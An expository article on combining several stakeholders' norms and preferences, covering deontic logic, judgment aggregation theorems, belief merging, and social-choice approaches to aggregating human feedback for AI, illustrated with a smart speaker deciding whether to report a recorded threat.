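# Combining the norms and preferences of several agents by logical reasoning

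## The problem of combining several agents' norms

When several people or institutions have a say in one decision, their rules can conflict. For example, a smart speaker that listens in a living room and stores its recordings could record a conversation about a possible plan to kill many people. Its user holds that the device should protect its users' privacy and that it should report information about a grave danger to society. Its manufacturer holds that the device should collect data without the user's explicit permission when there are signs of such a danger. The law requires the device to behave lawfully, and requires any company that does business in Norway, as this manufacturer does, to comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's law on personal data.

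*The Jiminy Advisor* (Liao, Pardo and colleagues, 2023) sets up this case so that the speaker cannot satisfy all of these rules at once. In its model, reporting the conversation fails to protect privacy, and collecting data without permission breaks the GDPR. (The real regulation allows some processing without consent, but the case only needs a clash of this sort.) The user, the manufacturer and the legislator are the stakeholders, meaning the agents whose norms or preferences the decision should take into account.

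Stakeholders can reach a joint answer by voting. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, examines what voting rules can and cannot do. Logicians, legal theorists and computer scientists have developed another method, in which one reasons from the content of the norms to work out what each requires, under what condition, and what follows when several apply to the same facts. Both methods first require a precise account of the stakeholders' norms or preferences.

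### Norms, preferences and detachment

A norm is a rule about what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden, or about what counts as what, and it usually has a condition. Logicians write it with an arrow from the condition to the conclusion, as in *the device collects data ⇒ the device protects privacy*. A normative system is the set of norms that one agent or authority puts forward, so the user's two rules are a small normative system. The simplest kind, as Liao and colleagues describe it, is a table that a stakeholder could fill in by hand, with a row for each situation and a column for each response (alert the authorities, alert the household, no alert). Such a table is easy to understand, but somebody has to list the situations beforehand, and the list has to stay short. Conditional rules cover more situations with less writing.

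A regulative norm creates an obligation when its condition holds, as the user's privacy rule does once the speaker collects data. A permissive norm permits something and can thereby make an exception to an obligation. For example, a therapist must keep what clients say confidential but may disclose it when a client is a threat to someone. Logicians long treated permission as the absence of a prohibition, a view that cannot account for a permission that overrides a prohibition. Broersen, Gabbay and colleagues (2013), in *Deontic Logic*, call this view naive and list explicit permission and permission as an exception among the notions that logicians now also use.

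A constitutive norm makes one fact count as another. For example, a signature counts as a contract only in the right context, and signing a blank sheet of paper commits nobody to anything. The signature is a brute fact, while the contract is an institutional fact, which exists only because some rule defines what counts as a contract.

Detachment is the step from a conditional norm and the facts to an actual obligation, permission or institutional fact. In the model of Liao and colleagues, it is a brute fact that the speaker's manufacturer is a registered company in Norway. The manufacturer's normative system contains a constitutive norm by which registration in Norway counts as doing business there, which yields the institutional fact that the manufacturer does business in Norway. The legal code contains a regulative norm by which doing business in Norway requires compliance with the GDPR.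 Together, this norm and the institutional fact yield an obligation for the manufacturer to comply. Neither normative system yields this obligation alone, because the legal norms in the model leave open what counts as doing business and the manufacturer's norms do not mention the GDPR.

Liao and colleagues apply the constitutive norms first, repeatedly, until they yield nothing new, and then apply the regulative and permissive norms to the result. They do not allow the reverse order. If a company ought to register in Norway, it does not follow that it does business there; that inference would be a kind of wishful thinking about institutions. They also leave out reasoning by cases. Suppose one norm forbids radios in the park, another forbids them in the classroom, and someone is in one place or the other. A person would conclude that the radio is forbidden, but the system does not derive this,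 because allowing the inference would make the computation harder.

A dilemma arises when the norms yield obligations that cannot all be met. The definition refers to the detached obligations rather than the norms because two norms with opposite conclusions do not always create a dilemma, since a permissive norm may make an exception to one of them. On the evening of the recording, the user faces a dilemma even before the other stakeholders' norms are considered, because the speaker collects data and so must protect privacy, but it has also found a threat and so must report it. Stakeholders can also disagree about what a situation counts as without yet disagreeing about what to do. If one holds that a conversation counts as blasphemy and another holds that it does not, they disagree about an institutional fact, which may lead to a dilemma about whether to call the police.

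A norm is a rule, whereas a preference is formally a relation between outcomes, read "at least as good as". A user might think it best for the speaker to alert the household, next best for it to stay silent, and worst for it to call the police. One can derive obligations from such a preference. Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre (2019), in *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning*, present a logic by Lennart Åqvist in which ψ is obligatory given φ exactly when ψ holds in all the best situations in which φ holds. Under this user's ranking, the speaker ought to alert the household if there is a threat. If there is a threat but the house is empty, the speaker can't alert the household, so it ought to stay silent. The ranking covers this second-best case, which a single norm about alerting the household would not.

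### Why standard deontic logic has no room for conflict

Deontic logic is the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. In its best-known system, standard deontic logic, O*p* means "it is obligatory that *p*", and *p* is defined as permitted when not-*p* is not obligatory. The system extends propositional logic by making every logical truth obligatory and adding two axioms.

- Axiom K: O(*p* → *q*) → (O*p* → O*q*). If a conditional is obligatory and so is its "if" part, then its "then" part is obligatory too.
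- Axiom D: ¬(O*p* ∧ O¬*p*). Nothing is obligatory together with its opposite.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) also calls axiom D "No Conflicts", and treats whether to accept it as one of the deepest divisions between deontic logics.

Let *p* stand for "the speaker reports the conversation". The user's reporting norm gives O*p*. The privacy norm gives O¬*p*, since reporting would breach privacy. Under Axiom D, both cannot hold, so the premises are contradictory, and in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction. One can derive that the speaker must report the conversation, that it must delete the recording, and that it must play jazz. The logic cannot distinguish the conclusions that the norms support from the ones they don't.

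This follows from the usual semantics, in which each possible world has a set of acceptable worlds, where everyone meets all the obligations that hold in the original world. Something is obligatory when it is true in every acceptable world, and axiom D corresponds to the requirement that at least one acceptable world exists. If reporting and not reporting were both obligatory, the speaker would both report the conversation and not report it in that world, which is impossible.

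If we delete axiom D and allow the set of acceptable worlds to be empty, everything still becomes obligatory, because every statement is trivially true in all members of an empty set. To prove this, suppose O*p* and O¬*p*. The principle of aggregation (if two things are each obligatory, so is their conjunction) gives O(*p* ∧ ¬*p*). Since a contradiction implies any statement *q*, the principle of inheritance (whatever an obligatory thing logically implies is obligatory too) then gives O*q*.

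Specifying which agent holds each obligation also does little to help. Beirlaen and Straßer (2012), in *Nonmonotonic reasoning with normative conflicts in multi-agent deontic logic*, add agents to standard deontic logic and test it on Sophocles' *Antigone*. Creon has declared the burial of Polyneices illegal because Polyneices was a traitor to the city. Polyneices' sister Antigone has a religious and family duty to bury him. In the logic, Antigone is obliged to bring about the burial and Creon is obliged to bring about that there is none. Since whatever an agent brings about is the case, Antigone's obligation implies that there ought to be a burial, and Creon's implies that there ought not to be one. Axiom D forbids this pair. Permissions cause the same problem. The law permits an adult Muslim in Western Europe to drink alcohol, but religious rules do not. Because standard deontic logic defines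 permission as the absence of a contrary obligation, this everyday situation produces a contradiction.

A logician could avoid the contradiction by giving each authority a separate obligation operator, one for the law and another for the religion. But the logic then gives no joint answer, because nothing connects what the law requires with what the religion requires, or either of them with what the person ought to do all things considered.

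Several repairs let one logic hold conflicting obligations without collapse, but each gives up a principle that looked harmless. Some logics restrict aggregation, so that O*p* and O¬*p* no longer combine into an obligation to do the impossible. Others, such as Lou Goble's, restrict inheritance. *Tolerating Deontic Conflicts by Adaptively Restricting Inheritance* (Strasser, Beirlaen and Meheus, 2012) builds on his work. Beirlaen and Straßer change negation so that a contradiction no longer implies everything. As a result, modus ponens, the inference from *p* and "if *p* then *q*" to *q*, is no longer generally valid. To recover some of the lost inferences, they assume that each conflict is absent unless the premises force it.

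A more radical change is to start from an explicit list of norms instead of a description of acceptable worlds. Benzmüller and colleagues call this the norm-based paradigm. Its central question is which norms apply, given certain facts and a set of conditional norms. The list can include norms that require incompatible actions. One argument for treating norms this way is that they are neither true nor false, so they cannot contradict each other as two statements can. A statement that *according to* certain norms John ought to leave the room, however, is true or false. Conflicts arise only when one detaches obligations, that is, derives them from the norms and the facts, and a method of combination can deal with them at that point.

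Few specialists would now defend axiom D as a general law about norms. Broersen and colleagues judge that the first deontic logics were unsuitable for analysing normative reasoning because they ruled out conflicts, and they call the "standard" in "standard deontic logic" a misnomer. Representing a conflict does not settle it, however, and the speaker still has to do something with the recording.

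### A vote among seven agents

Suppose that seven agents vote on the matter. They consider three propositions:

- *p*: this recording counts as a threat.
- *q*: threats must be reported.
- *r*: this recording must be reported.

All seven accept that *r* holds exactly when *p* and *q* both do. In the terms used above, *p* is an institutional fact, *q* expresses a regulative norm, and *r* is the obligation that one detaches from them. The list of what each agent submits is the profile:

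| Agents | *p* | *q* | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three agents | yes | yes | yes |
| Two agents | yes | no | no |
| Two agents | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes (5 to 2) | yes (5 to 2) | no (4 to 3) |

The majority view can be inconsistent even though every agent is consistent. Here the group holds that the recording counts as a threat and that threats must be reported, but denies that this recording must be reported. This happens because five of the seven agents accept *p* and five accept *q*, but only three accept both, which is less than a majority.

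The best-known version of the problem comes from law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* recounts an example by Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager, in which a court of three judges has to decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. The defendant is liable if and only if the contract forbade a certain action and the defendant did it. One judge accepts both conditions, and the other two each reject a different one. Each condition therefore has majority support, but two of the three judges reject liability. Lawyers call this the doctrinal paradox. In 2001 Philip Pettit introduced the broader name *discursive dilemma*, because the problem can arise in any group that has to take a common position on connected propositions, whether or not a legal doctrine connects them.

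A court can avoid the inconsistency by voting on fewer questions. Under the premise-based procedure, the agents vote only on *p* and *q* and derive *r* by logic, so the speaker reports the recording. Under the conclusion-based procedure, they vote only on *r*, and the speaker keeps quiet. Whoever chooses the procedure therefore chooses the outcome, and the votes give no reason to prefer either procedure, since both results have majority support.

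Combining preferences by majority vote raises a similar problem, which the Marquis de Condorcet found in 1785. One majority may prefer *x* to *y*, another *y* to *z*, and a third *z* to *x*, so no option beats both of the others. Judgment aggregation is the branch of social choice theory that combines yes/no judgments on logically connected propositions. Its impossibility theorems show that the difficulty extends far beyond majority rule.

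### Counting views and reasoning from norms

The result of a voting rule depends on who holds a view, and usually on how many hold it. When the seven agents vote on each proposition separately, the result on *r* depends only on their seven answers about *r*. The vote does not take into account that *p* and *q* together imply *r*, which is how the group ends up contradicting itself.

Logical aggregation works from what the norms require and what they imply. For the seven agents, the first step would be to find out why some of them reject *p* or *q*. Perhaps the two who reject *p* think that the voices came from a film, and the two who reject *q* hold that a device in a home should never pass on a private conversation. The table of votes records each objection only as two agents saying no, but the objections need different replies. Somebody can find out whether a film was playing, while whether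 privacy comes before reporting depends on other norms, their exceptions, and perhaps the authority behind them.

The obligation to comply with the GDPR follows from a norm of the manufacturer and a norm of the law taken together, but not from either stakeholder's norms alone. Counting the conclusions that each stakeholder reaches alone would therefore miss it, whatever weight each vote had.

Liao and colleagues reject both majority rule and a fixed order of priority for their speaker, such as always putting the law before the manufacturer or the user before the regulator. They think a yes or no from each stakeholder is too little information for a decision. It is also unclear what a vote would count, since a legislature acts for millions of people and a user perhaps for a family of four. But numbers can still be relevant. If five of seven careful listeners think that a recording contains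 a threat, that is some evidence that it does, and a method that ignores the count loses that evidence.

Some methods combine voting with logical reasoning. In the premise-based procedure, agents vote on the premises, and the conclusion is derived logically from the results. Distance-based merging goes further. It considers only outcomes consistent with the rule connecting *p*, *q* and *r*, measures how far each is from each agent's judgments, and in its most common form picks the outcome with the smallest total distance. Logic determines which outcomes are candidates, and the number of agents on each side influences which candidate wins. Since some methods involve both voting and logical aggregation, it is more useful to ask how much a method's result depends on counting than to classify it as one or the other.

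Logical approaches fall into four families. Belief merging treats each stakeholder's submission as a logical theory and looks for one consistent theory that keeps as much of the submissions as possible while satisfying a set of required formulas, called integrity constraints. Ranking methods order the norms, or the authorities that issued them, by priority and let the higher norm prevail when two conflict. Argumentation methods build arguments from the norms, draw a graph of which argument defeats which, and select a set of arguments that can be accepted together. The fourth family looks for norms that every stakeholder could accept on reflection, even if no one proposed them at first.

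## Voting on norms and preferences

A vote has several advantages that a method based on reasoning would have to match, including equal treatment. Social choice theorists call a voting rule anonymous if swapping two voters' ballots never changes the result. Under such a rule, a manufacturer's ballot counts as much as a user's. Under a logical method, somebody has to decide which norms outrank others, or which arguments defeat others, and this decision may favour one stakeholder without anyone noticing.

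Voters also don't need to agree on reasons. The four agents who oppose reporting the recording have two different reasons, but they can outvote the other three without resolving that difference. This helps when the reasons come from different religions or ethical theories, since arguments between those may never end. Slavkovik (2016), in *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation*, observes that people who face complex collective decisions seem to prefer talking until they reach a consensus, though they don't always reach it by fair or democratic means.

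Because a voting rule is a function from ballots to results, one can prove how it behaves in every possible case. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which three people rate something from 0 to 10. Two give it a 6, and the third thinks it deserves a 3. If the rule takes the average, the third person can lower the result from 5 to 4 by giving a 0 instead. If it takes the median, the result is 6 either way, and one can prove that nobody who wants the result to be close to their true rating ever gains by lying. Anyone with the ballots can also check the result by recalculating it. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (2025) makes the related point that transparent aggregation lets stakeholders see what weight their values received.

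### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 Kenneth Arrow asked whether any rule could turn individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking while meeting a few modest conditions:

- The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- The group ranking compares every two options and is transitive, so if the group puts *x* above *y* and *y* above *z*, it also puts *x* above *z*.
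- The group's ranking of *x* against *y* depends only on how the individuals rank *x* against *y*. This is the independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- If everyone prefers *x* to *y*, so does the group.

Arrow proved that only dictatorships meet all four conditions. In a dictatorship, one person's preference for *x* over *y* becomes the group's preference, whatever the others want. Majority voting between pairs of options isn't a dictatorship, and it fails the second condition because it can produce Condorcet's cycles.

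According to Conitzer and colleagues, the general lesson is to weaken the third condition. Many rules then become available, but they disagree with each other. Conitzer and colleagues illustrate this with 23 voters and three options. Suppose that the options are the speaker's:

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | alert household | call police | stay silent |
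| 4 | alert household | stay silent | call police |
| 9 | call police | stay silent | alert household |
| 4 | stay silent | alert household | call police |
| 2 | stay silent | call police | alert household |

The Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place. Silence wins with 25 points, against 24 for the police and 20 for the household. Instant runoff removes the option with the fewest first places, which is silence, and the household then beats the police by 12 votes to 11. The majorities between pairs of options form a cycle here, and a third rule, ranked pairs, drops the narrowest of them, which puts the police first. All three rules treat the voters equally, but the speaker would act differently under each.

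### The List-Pettit theorem

Arrow's theorem is about rankings, while the seven agents gave yes/no judgments. For judgments, Christian List and Philip Pettit proved a similar theorem in 2002. List (2009), in *The theory of judgment aggregation*, states its conditions:

- **Universal domain.** The rule works for every combination of individual judgments, as long as each agent's own judgments are consistent and complete. They are complete if the agent accepts either each proposition or its negation.
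- **Collective rationality.** The group's judgments are always consistent and complete too.
- **Systematicity.** The group's judgment on a proposition depends only on the agents' judgments on that same proposition, and the rule applies the same test to every proposition.
- **Anonymity.** All agents have equal weight.

If the agents judge *p*, *q* and "*p* and *q*", no rule meets all four conditions. The same is true if "*p* or *q*" or "if *p* then *q*" replaces "*p* and *q*".

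This is because, under anonymity and systematicity, only the number of agents who accept a proposition can matter. If four supporters are enough for one proposition, they are enough for any other, including a negation. Suppose the seven agents' views change slightly, so that three accept both *p* and *q*, one accepts only *p*, one accepts only *q*, and two accept neither. Four agents then accept *p*, four accept *q*, and four accept that "*p* and *q*" is false. The rule must therefore accept all three of these propositions or none of them. Accepting all three is inconsistent. If the rule accepts none, completeness requires it to accept not-*p*, not-*q* and "*p* and *q*", which is also inconsistent.

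A similar profile exists for every odd number of agents of three or more. With an even number, a profile in which half accept *p* and half reject it is enough, since *p* and not-*p* then have equal support. The argument doesn't rely on a majority, so changing the number of votes needed doesn't help.

Later theorems reach similar results from other conditions. For example, Marc Pauly and Martin van Hees showed that without the anonymity requirement, only dictatorships satisfy the other conditions. The theory also covers rankings, because one can write a ranking as a set of judgments of the form "*x* is preferable to *y*". Condorcet's cycle is then another case of inconsistent majority judgments.

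### Giving up a condition

Any rule has to break at least one of the conditions. List discusses several ways to do this.

A group can give up universal domain and hope that profiles with inconsistent majorities don't occur. Majority voting gives consistent results if the agents can line up so that, for each proposition, everyone who accepts it is on one side of everyone who rejects it. With an odd number of agents, the majority then agrees with the agent in the middle, whose judgments are consistent. A society with a strong left-right divide might form such a line, and discussion might bring other groups closer to one. The seven agents in the original profile can't form such a line. If those who accept only *p* are at one end and those who accept only *q* are at the other, the three who accept *r* have agents who reject it on both sides. Any other order splits the supporters of *p* or of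 *q*.

The group can also leave some questions open. If every proposition needs more than two thirds of the votes, the group's judgments on *p*, *q* and *r* can't be inconsistent, because any three majorities of that size share at least one agent, who would have to hold the same inconsistent views. For seven agents, this means five votes. Both *p* and *q* get five, but *r* gets three and not-*r* gets four. The group holds that the recording counts as a threat and that threats must be reported, but takes no position on whether this recording must be reported. These judgments are consistent, but they don't settle what the speaker should do. One could require the group to accept whatever follows from its other judgments. But if the other conditions stay in place, then for many sets of propositions the only rules left are oligarchies, where the group accepts exactly what all members of some fixed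 set accept. If all agents have equal weight, that set includes everyone, so a single agent can block any proposition.

List thinks the most promising option is to give up independence, the part of systematicity that requires the group to decide each proposition separately. The premise-based procedure does this by deriving *r* from the votes on *p* and *q*. The speaker must therefore report the recording, even though four of the seven agents think it need not.

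The procedure can even produce a decision that every agent opposes. Suppose that reporting also requires a third premise, that the microphone was working properly. If each of three agents rejects a different premise, every premise passes by two votes to one, so the group decides to report, although all three agents are against it.

Agents can also gain by lying. The two agents who accept *q* but reject *p* don't want the recording reported. If both pretend to reject *q*, then *q* gets only three votes, so the speaker stays silent. In a court of three judges, one judge could do this alone. Franz Dietrich and List proved that a rule prevents such manipulation exactly when it satisfies independence and extra support for a proposition never turns it from accepted to rejected.

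Someone must also decide which propositions are the premises. A more general procedure takes the propositions in a fixed order and accepts the majority view on each unless it conflicts with earlier decisions. If the seven agents start with *p* and *q*, the speaker reports. If they start with *r* and continue with *p*, they decide against reporting and accept that the recording counts as a threat, so they have to conclude that threats need not be reported, although five of them think otherwise. If they take *q* second, they conclude instead that the recording isn't a threat. Whoever sets the order can therefore choose between three outcomes. This may be acceptable when some propositions have priority, as constitutional law has over ordinary law.

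The conclusion-based procedure, which keeps the speaker silent, respects the majority's view of what to do but leaves the group with no position on *p* or *q*. The group can't explain its decision to the household, and it still hasn't settled whether threats must be reported when the next recording arrives. This is a serious defect for courts, which, as Slavkovik points out, have to justify their verdicts.

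Distance-based merging also gives up independence, but nobody has to choose premises.

### Proposals for AI systems

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train language models, has to combine the views of people who disagree. People compare responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. A reward model learns to predict these choices by giving each response a score, and further training makes the language model more likely to produce responses with high scores. In their position paper, Conitzer and colleagues argue that this method combines people's views in an opaque or flawed way, and that developers should instead use an explicit rule from social choice theory.

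They sketch several designs. In one, a jury ranks several responses to the same prompt, and a voting rule combines the rankings before the reward model learns from them. In another, a model learns to predict how different evaluators would rate a response. When a user asks a question, the system generates many answers, predicts how a representative panel would rate them, and returns the winner of this simulated vote. A third design treats ethical principles as the voters. Evaluators justify their rankings by saying how well each response satisfies the principles on a fixed list, and the system learns to rate responses by each principle and to combine the ratings.

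*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys more recent work on the voting rules that developers already use without intending to. With unlimited data and a reward model that can give any score to any response, the standard training method ranks responses exactly as the Borda count would. It therefore favours responses that most people find acceptable over those that some love and others hate. Many developers first reduce each comparison to the majority's choice, which changes the voting rule to one that counts how many head-to-head contests each response wins.

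The Borda count is also sensitive to clones, which are options that are nearly the same. Conitzer and colleagues illustrate the general problem with a group of diners, 52% of whom prefer a Chinese restaurant to an Indian one. If the Chinese restaurant's two floors are listed as separate options, its supporters may split evenly between them, and the Indian restaurant wins with 48% of first choices. Clones are common among language model responses because a model can phrase one answer in many ways, and the number of paraphrases in the training data can affect the scores. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbours, though someone still has to define what counts as close.

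Real reward models can't score each response independently, and this causes a worse failure. In a simplified model where the score is a weighted sum of a response's features, one response can get a higher score even though every evaluator prefers the other. Ordinary voting rules never do this. The theorem shows that such cases exist, but not how often they occur in practice.

One alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, skips the scores and trains the model to produce responses that people prefer, on average, to those of any rival model. If majority preferences form a cycle, the model can spread its answers over several responses instead of picking one arbitrarily. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) shows how to maximise the total welfare of a population efficiently when preferences depend linearly on features, and applies the method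 to real preferences about kidney allocation, food distribution, chatbot responses and trolley problems. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) proposes treating a whole AI system as a voting rule with the stakeholders as voters, and criticises current systems for often giving them no vote. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British public funding body, funds a project on aggregating safety preferences for AI, which produced *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026).

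The effect on products seems small so far. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) report in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* that nobody has yet applied the recent social choice methods to widely available models. Some researchers also question the aim. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) points out that majorities have endorsed discriminatory norms, and that "aggregate preference" in practice means the preferences of whoever the developer paid to give feedback. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) finds that the argument that people would be better off with a say in an AI's behaviour still needs much more work. The first of these objections applies to any method that starts from what people happen to want, including the logical ones.

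### What a vote on verdicts leaves out

The main objection to voting is that a verdict contains much less information than the norms behind it. *Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2018), an earlier version of the work on the smart speaker, gives the example of a smart home that detects a teenager smoking marijuana where this is illegal. The home can do nothing, alert the parents, or alert both the parents and the police. The family's norms require the home to alert the parents and, once they know, not to alert the police. The manufacturer's norm forbids reporting customers to the police unless the law requires it. The law requires illegal behaviour to be reported to the police.

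Suppose each stakeholder votes on the basis of its own norms. The family and the manufacturer vote against alerting the police, and the law loses two to one. But the manufacturer's norm makes an exception for what the law requires, and the law requires a report here, so the norm no longer supports the manufacturer's vote. The three votes don't reveal this because they leave out the exception. The manufacturer could check the law before voting, but that would mean applying one stakeholder's norm to another's, which is what the logical methods set out to do, and the vote would only record the result.

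People state their wishes with conditions and exceptions when they get the chance. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed 1,500 answers, from people in 75 countries, to the question of how an AI language model should behave. Some respondents wrote that it should never sound human "unless otherwise asked", or should avoid aggressive language unless the user expressly requests it. Truthfulness was the most common wish, at 49%, but some people meant that the model should cite sources, some that it should follow experts, and others that it should say unpopular things. A choice between two responses can't express these conditions or differences in meaning. The evidence is limited because the survey question itself invited people to describe how the AI should adapt to different contexts, and two human coders agreed only moderately on which values an answer expressed.

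### Voting on the reasons

Defenders of judgment aggregation can reply that agents can vote on reasons as well as verdicts, as the seven agents did when they voted on *p* and *q*. The propositions can also be more complex. *A generalised model of judgment aggregation* (Dietrich 2004) extends the theory beyond classical logic, partly because classical logic represents "if *p* then *q*" badly. The agents could therefore vote on a conditional norm such as "if this is a threat, it must be reported". Agents who oppose reporting can then say whether they dispute the facts or the norm.

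How well this works depends on what "if" means. In classical logic, "if *p* then *r*" is true whenever *p* is false, so "if the sun stops shining, we burn" is true simply because the sun hasn't stopped shining. To deny the conditional is to say that *p* is true and *r* is false. But someone who denies that threats must be reported isn't claiming that there is a threat. Dietrich (2010), in *The possibility of judgment aggregation on agendas with subjunctive implications*, reads the conditional as a statement about what would hold if *p* were true. On this reading, a group can vote separately on *p*, "if *p* then *r*" and *r* and always reach a consistent result, provided that the numbers of votes they need satisfy

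votes needed for *r* ≤ votes needed for *p* + votes needed for "if *p* then *r*" − number of agents.

The right-hand side is the smallest possible number of agents who accept both *p* and the conditional when both pass. These agents must also accept *r*, so if there are enough of them to pass *r*, the group can't contradict itself.

For the seven agents, let *q* be the conditional norm, and drop the assumption that only threats need reporting. Suppose that *r* needs four votes, *p* five and the conditional six, which satisfies the formula since 5 + 6 − 7 = 4. Then *p* passes with five votes, the conditional falls one vote short, *r* fails with three, and the speaker need not report. The group reaches this consistent result by counting votes on each proposition separately, but the conditional norm fails even though five of the seven agents support it. If *p* needed six votes and the conditional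 five, the group would instead deny that there was a threat. Under the classical reading, consistency would require unanimity for *p* but only one vote each for the conditional and for *r*, which no group would want. Dietrich doesn't recommend separate votes in general, since they ignore why people accept or reject *r*.

Exceptions are harder to handle in Dietrich's logic, because *p* and "if *p* then *r*" always imply *r*. If the group accepts that threats must be reported and that this is a threat, it must accept that the speaker should report it, even if all seven agents agree that this case is an exception. The agents therefore have to include the exception in the condition, as in "if this is a threat and it was not made in confidence, it must be reported".

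Dietrich's result extends to conditions with several parts, but each additional part makes the thresholds stricter. Suppose again that *r* needs four of the seven votes. Under the formula, even if the norm itself needs all seven, the parts of its condition can have only three dissenting votes in total. Three parts with the same threshold therefore need six votes each, and if there are four parts, at least one needs all seven. The premise-based procedure avoids these thresholds, but more premises make it easier for the group to reach a conclusion that every agent rejects. With either method, whoever writes the ballot must list the exceptions in advance, including those that come from another stakeholder's norms.

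Each agent's judgments must also be consistent before the vote. The speaker's user has conflicting norms and would have to resolve that conflict first, but a theory of voting doesn't explain how.

The agents could instead vote on which norms to adopt. Both the reporting norm and the privacy norm might win a majority, but the speaker can't obey both when it records a threat. The group could then vote on what to do with the recording, but that would again be a vote on a verdict. Otherwise, the group has to work out an answer from the content of the norms it has adopted.

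## Merging norms into one consistent set

According to *An Introduction to Belief Merging and its Links with Judgment Aggregation* (Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis, 2017), belief merging aims to define a group's beliefs from those of its members and some constraints that the result must respect. In *Morphologic for knowledge dynamics*, Bloch, Lang and colleagues (2018) also let the members' formulas stand for opinions, desires or goals, and other logicians include norms.

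The method works best when the submissions fit together. For example, the manufacturer's norm about doing business in Norway doesn't conflict with the law's norm about the GDPR, so the group adopts both. The manufacturer's obligation to comply then follows from the merged theory. When submissions conflict, the group gives up only what it must to resolve the conflict, so a stakeholder who loses on one point keeps the rest of its submission. Because the result is a theory instead of a single decision, the group can also apply it to the next recording.

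### Maximal consistent subsets

The simplest way to merge is to pool all the formulas and remove as few as possible to make the rest consistent. The result is a maximal consistent subset, which becomes inconsistent if one adds any other formula from the pool. There are usually several such subsets. The group can pick one, or accept only what follows from all of them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of four medical experts who assess vaccines A, B, C and D. Two say A and B are effective. Another says D is effective but A isn't. The last says A is effective, and C is effective if B is. Their pooled claims conflict only about A, so there are two maximal consistent subsets, which differ only in whether A is effective. Both imply that B, C and D are effective. The panel can therefore recommend C, which no expert had recommended outright. But it reaches no conclusion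 about A, although three of the four experts think A works, because the pool doesn't record who said what.

This loss is more serious for the seven agents who judged whether a recording counts as a threat (*p*), whether threats must be reported (*q*), and whether this recording must be reported (*r*). Their pool contains all three propositions and all three negations. If we fix the rule that *r* holds exactly when *p* and *q* both do, there are four maximal consistent subsets. One of them rejects all three propositions, which none of the agents does. The four subsets share only the rule, so the group still has no answer to any of the three questions.

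The result also depends on wording. Suppose a user submits two wishes, "alert the household" and "call the police", and the manufacturer submits "don't call the police". Both maximal consistent subsets contain the wish to alert the household, so it stays in the result. If the user had written a single sentence, "alert the household and call the police", one subset would contain only this sentence and the other only the manufacturer's wish. Alerting the household would no longer follow from both subsets, although the user wants the same thing.

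One can defend this for legal norms. If a legislature enacts two separate provisions, a court can strike down one and keep the other, while a single provision may make sense only as a whole. Among ordinary stakeholders, though, the method gives an advantage to those who know to split their wishes into many short sentences.

### The postulates of Konieczny and Pino Pérez

Sébastien Konieczny and Ramón Pino Pérez developed what is now the standard framework around the turn of the century, and Konieczny and Pino Pérez (2011), in *Logic Based Merging*, review the work that followed. In their framework, the profile lists every agent's submission separately, so that two agents who submit the same theory count as two. The integrity constraint contains whatever the result must satisfy, such as a budget, a law of nature or the rule connecting *p*, *q* and *r*. A merging operator takes a profile and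 a constraint and returns a merged theory. It must meet nine postulates:

- IC0: The result satisfies the constraint.
- IC1: If the constraint is consistent, so is the result.
- IC2: If all the submissions are consistent with each other and with the constraint, the result is simply all of them together.
- IC3: The result depends on what the submissions and the constraint mean, not on how the agents word them.
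- IC4: When the operator merges two submissions that both satisfy the constraint, it doesn't favour either. The result is compatible with one exactly when it is compatible with the other.
- IC5 and IC6: If two groups merge their theories separately and the results are compatible, the result for everyone together is the combination of the two.
- IC7 and IC8: If the constraint becomes stricter and some of the chosen outcomes still satisfy it, the new result consists of exactly those outcomes.

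Konieczny and Pino Pérez illustrate the framework with the owners of a block of flats, who may build a tennis court, a swimming pool or a car park. The constraint is that building two or more of these would raise the yearly charges. IC0 requires the owners' decision to satisfy this constraint, so they can't choose two facilities and assume that the charges will stay the same. By IC7 and IC8, if they choose the pool from the full list, they still choose it when the car park is no longer an option.

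*On Consensus in Belief Merging* proves that no merging operator can satisfy both IC2 and IC6 while always producing a result compatible with what each agent submitted. Suppose one agent wants the recording reported and another doesn't. To be compatible with both, their merged result must leave the question open. A third agent then joins who wants the recording reported. By IC2, the result for this agent alone is to report. That is compatible with the pair's open result, so by IC6 the result for all three must be to report, which is incompatible with what the second agent submitted. A group that wants compatibility with every agent must therefore give up IC2 or IC6. The paper keeps IC2 as the more central postulate.

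The nine postulates don't settle how much the number of agents supporting a position should matter, so Konieczny and Pino Pérez add two alternatives. Under the majority postulate, a submission prevails if enough agents repeat it. The arbitration postulate instead favours outcomes in the middle. Suppose two agents would each choose the same outcome, but from different menus. If the two together have no preference among the options that are on only one of the menus, the postulate requires them to choose the shared outcome from the combined menu.

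In an example from Konieczny's *Belief Change Tools for Negotiation in Multi-Agent Systems*, Ally and Brian want to go to a restaurant and to the cinema, while Charles wants to do neither. A majority merging operator selects both outings. An arbitration operator selects only one, so each friend gets one of their two wishes.

### Choosing the closest possible worlds

A possible world is a complete assignment of "yes" and "no" to the propositions. Konieczny and Pino Pérez proved that an operator meets the nine postulates exactly when the possible worlds can be suitably ordered for each profile, from closest to farthest, so that the result always consists of the closest worlds that satisfy the constraint. Among other conditions, a suitable ordering puts worlds that satisfy every submission first, and if two groups both place one world ahead of another, the combined group must do so too. Defining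 a merging operator therefore means specifying how far each world is from a profile.

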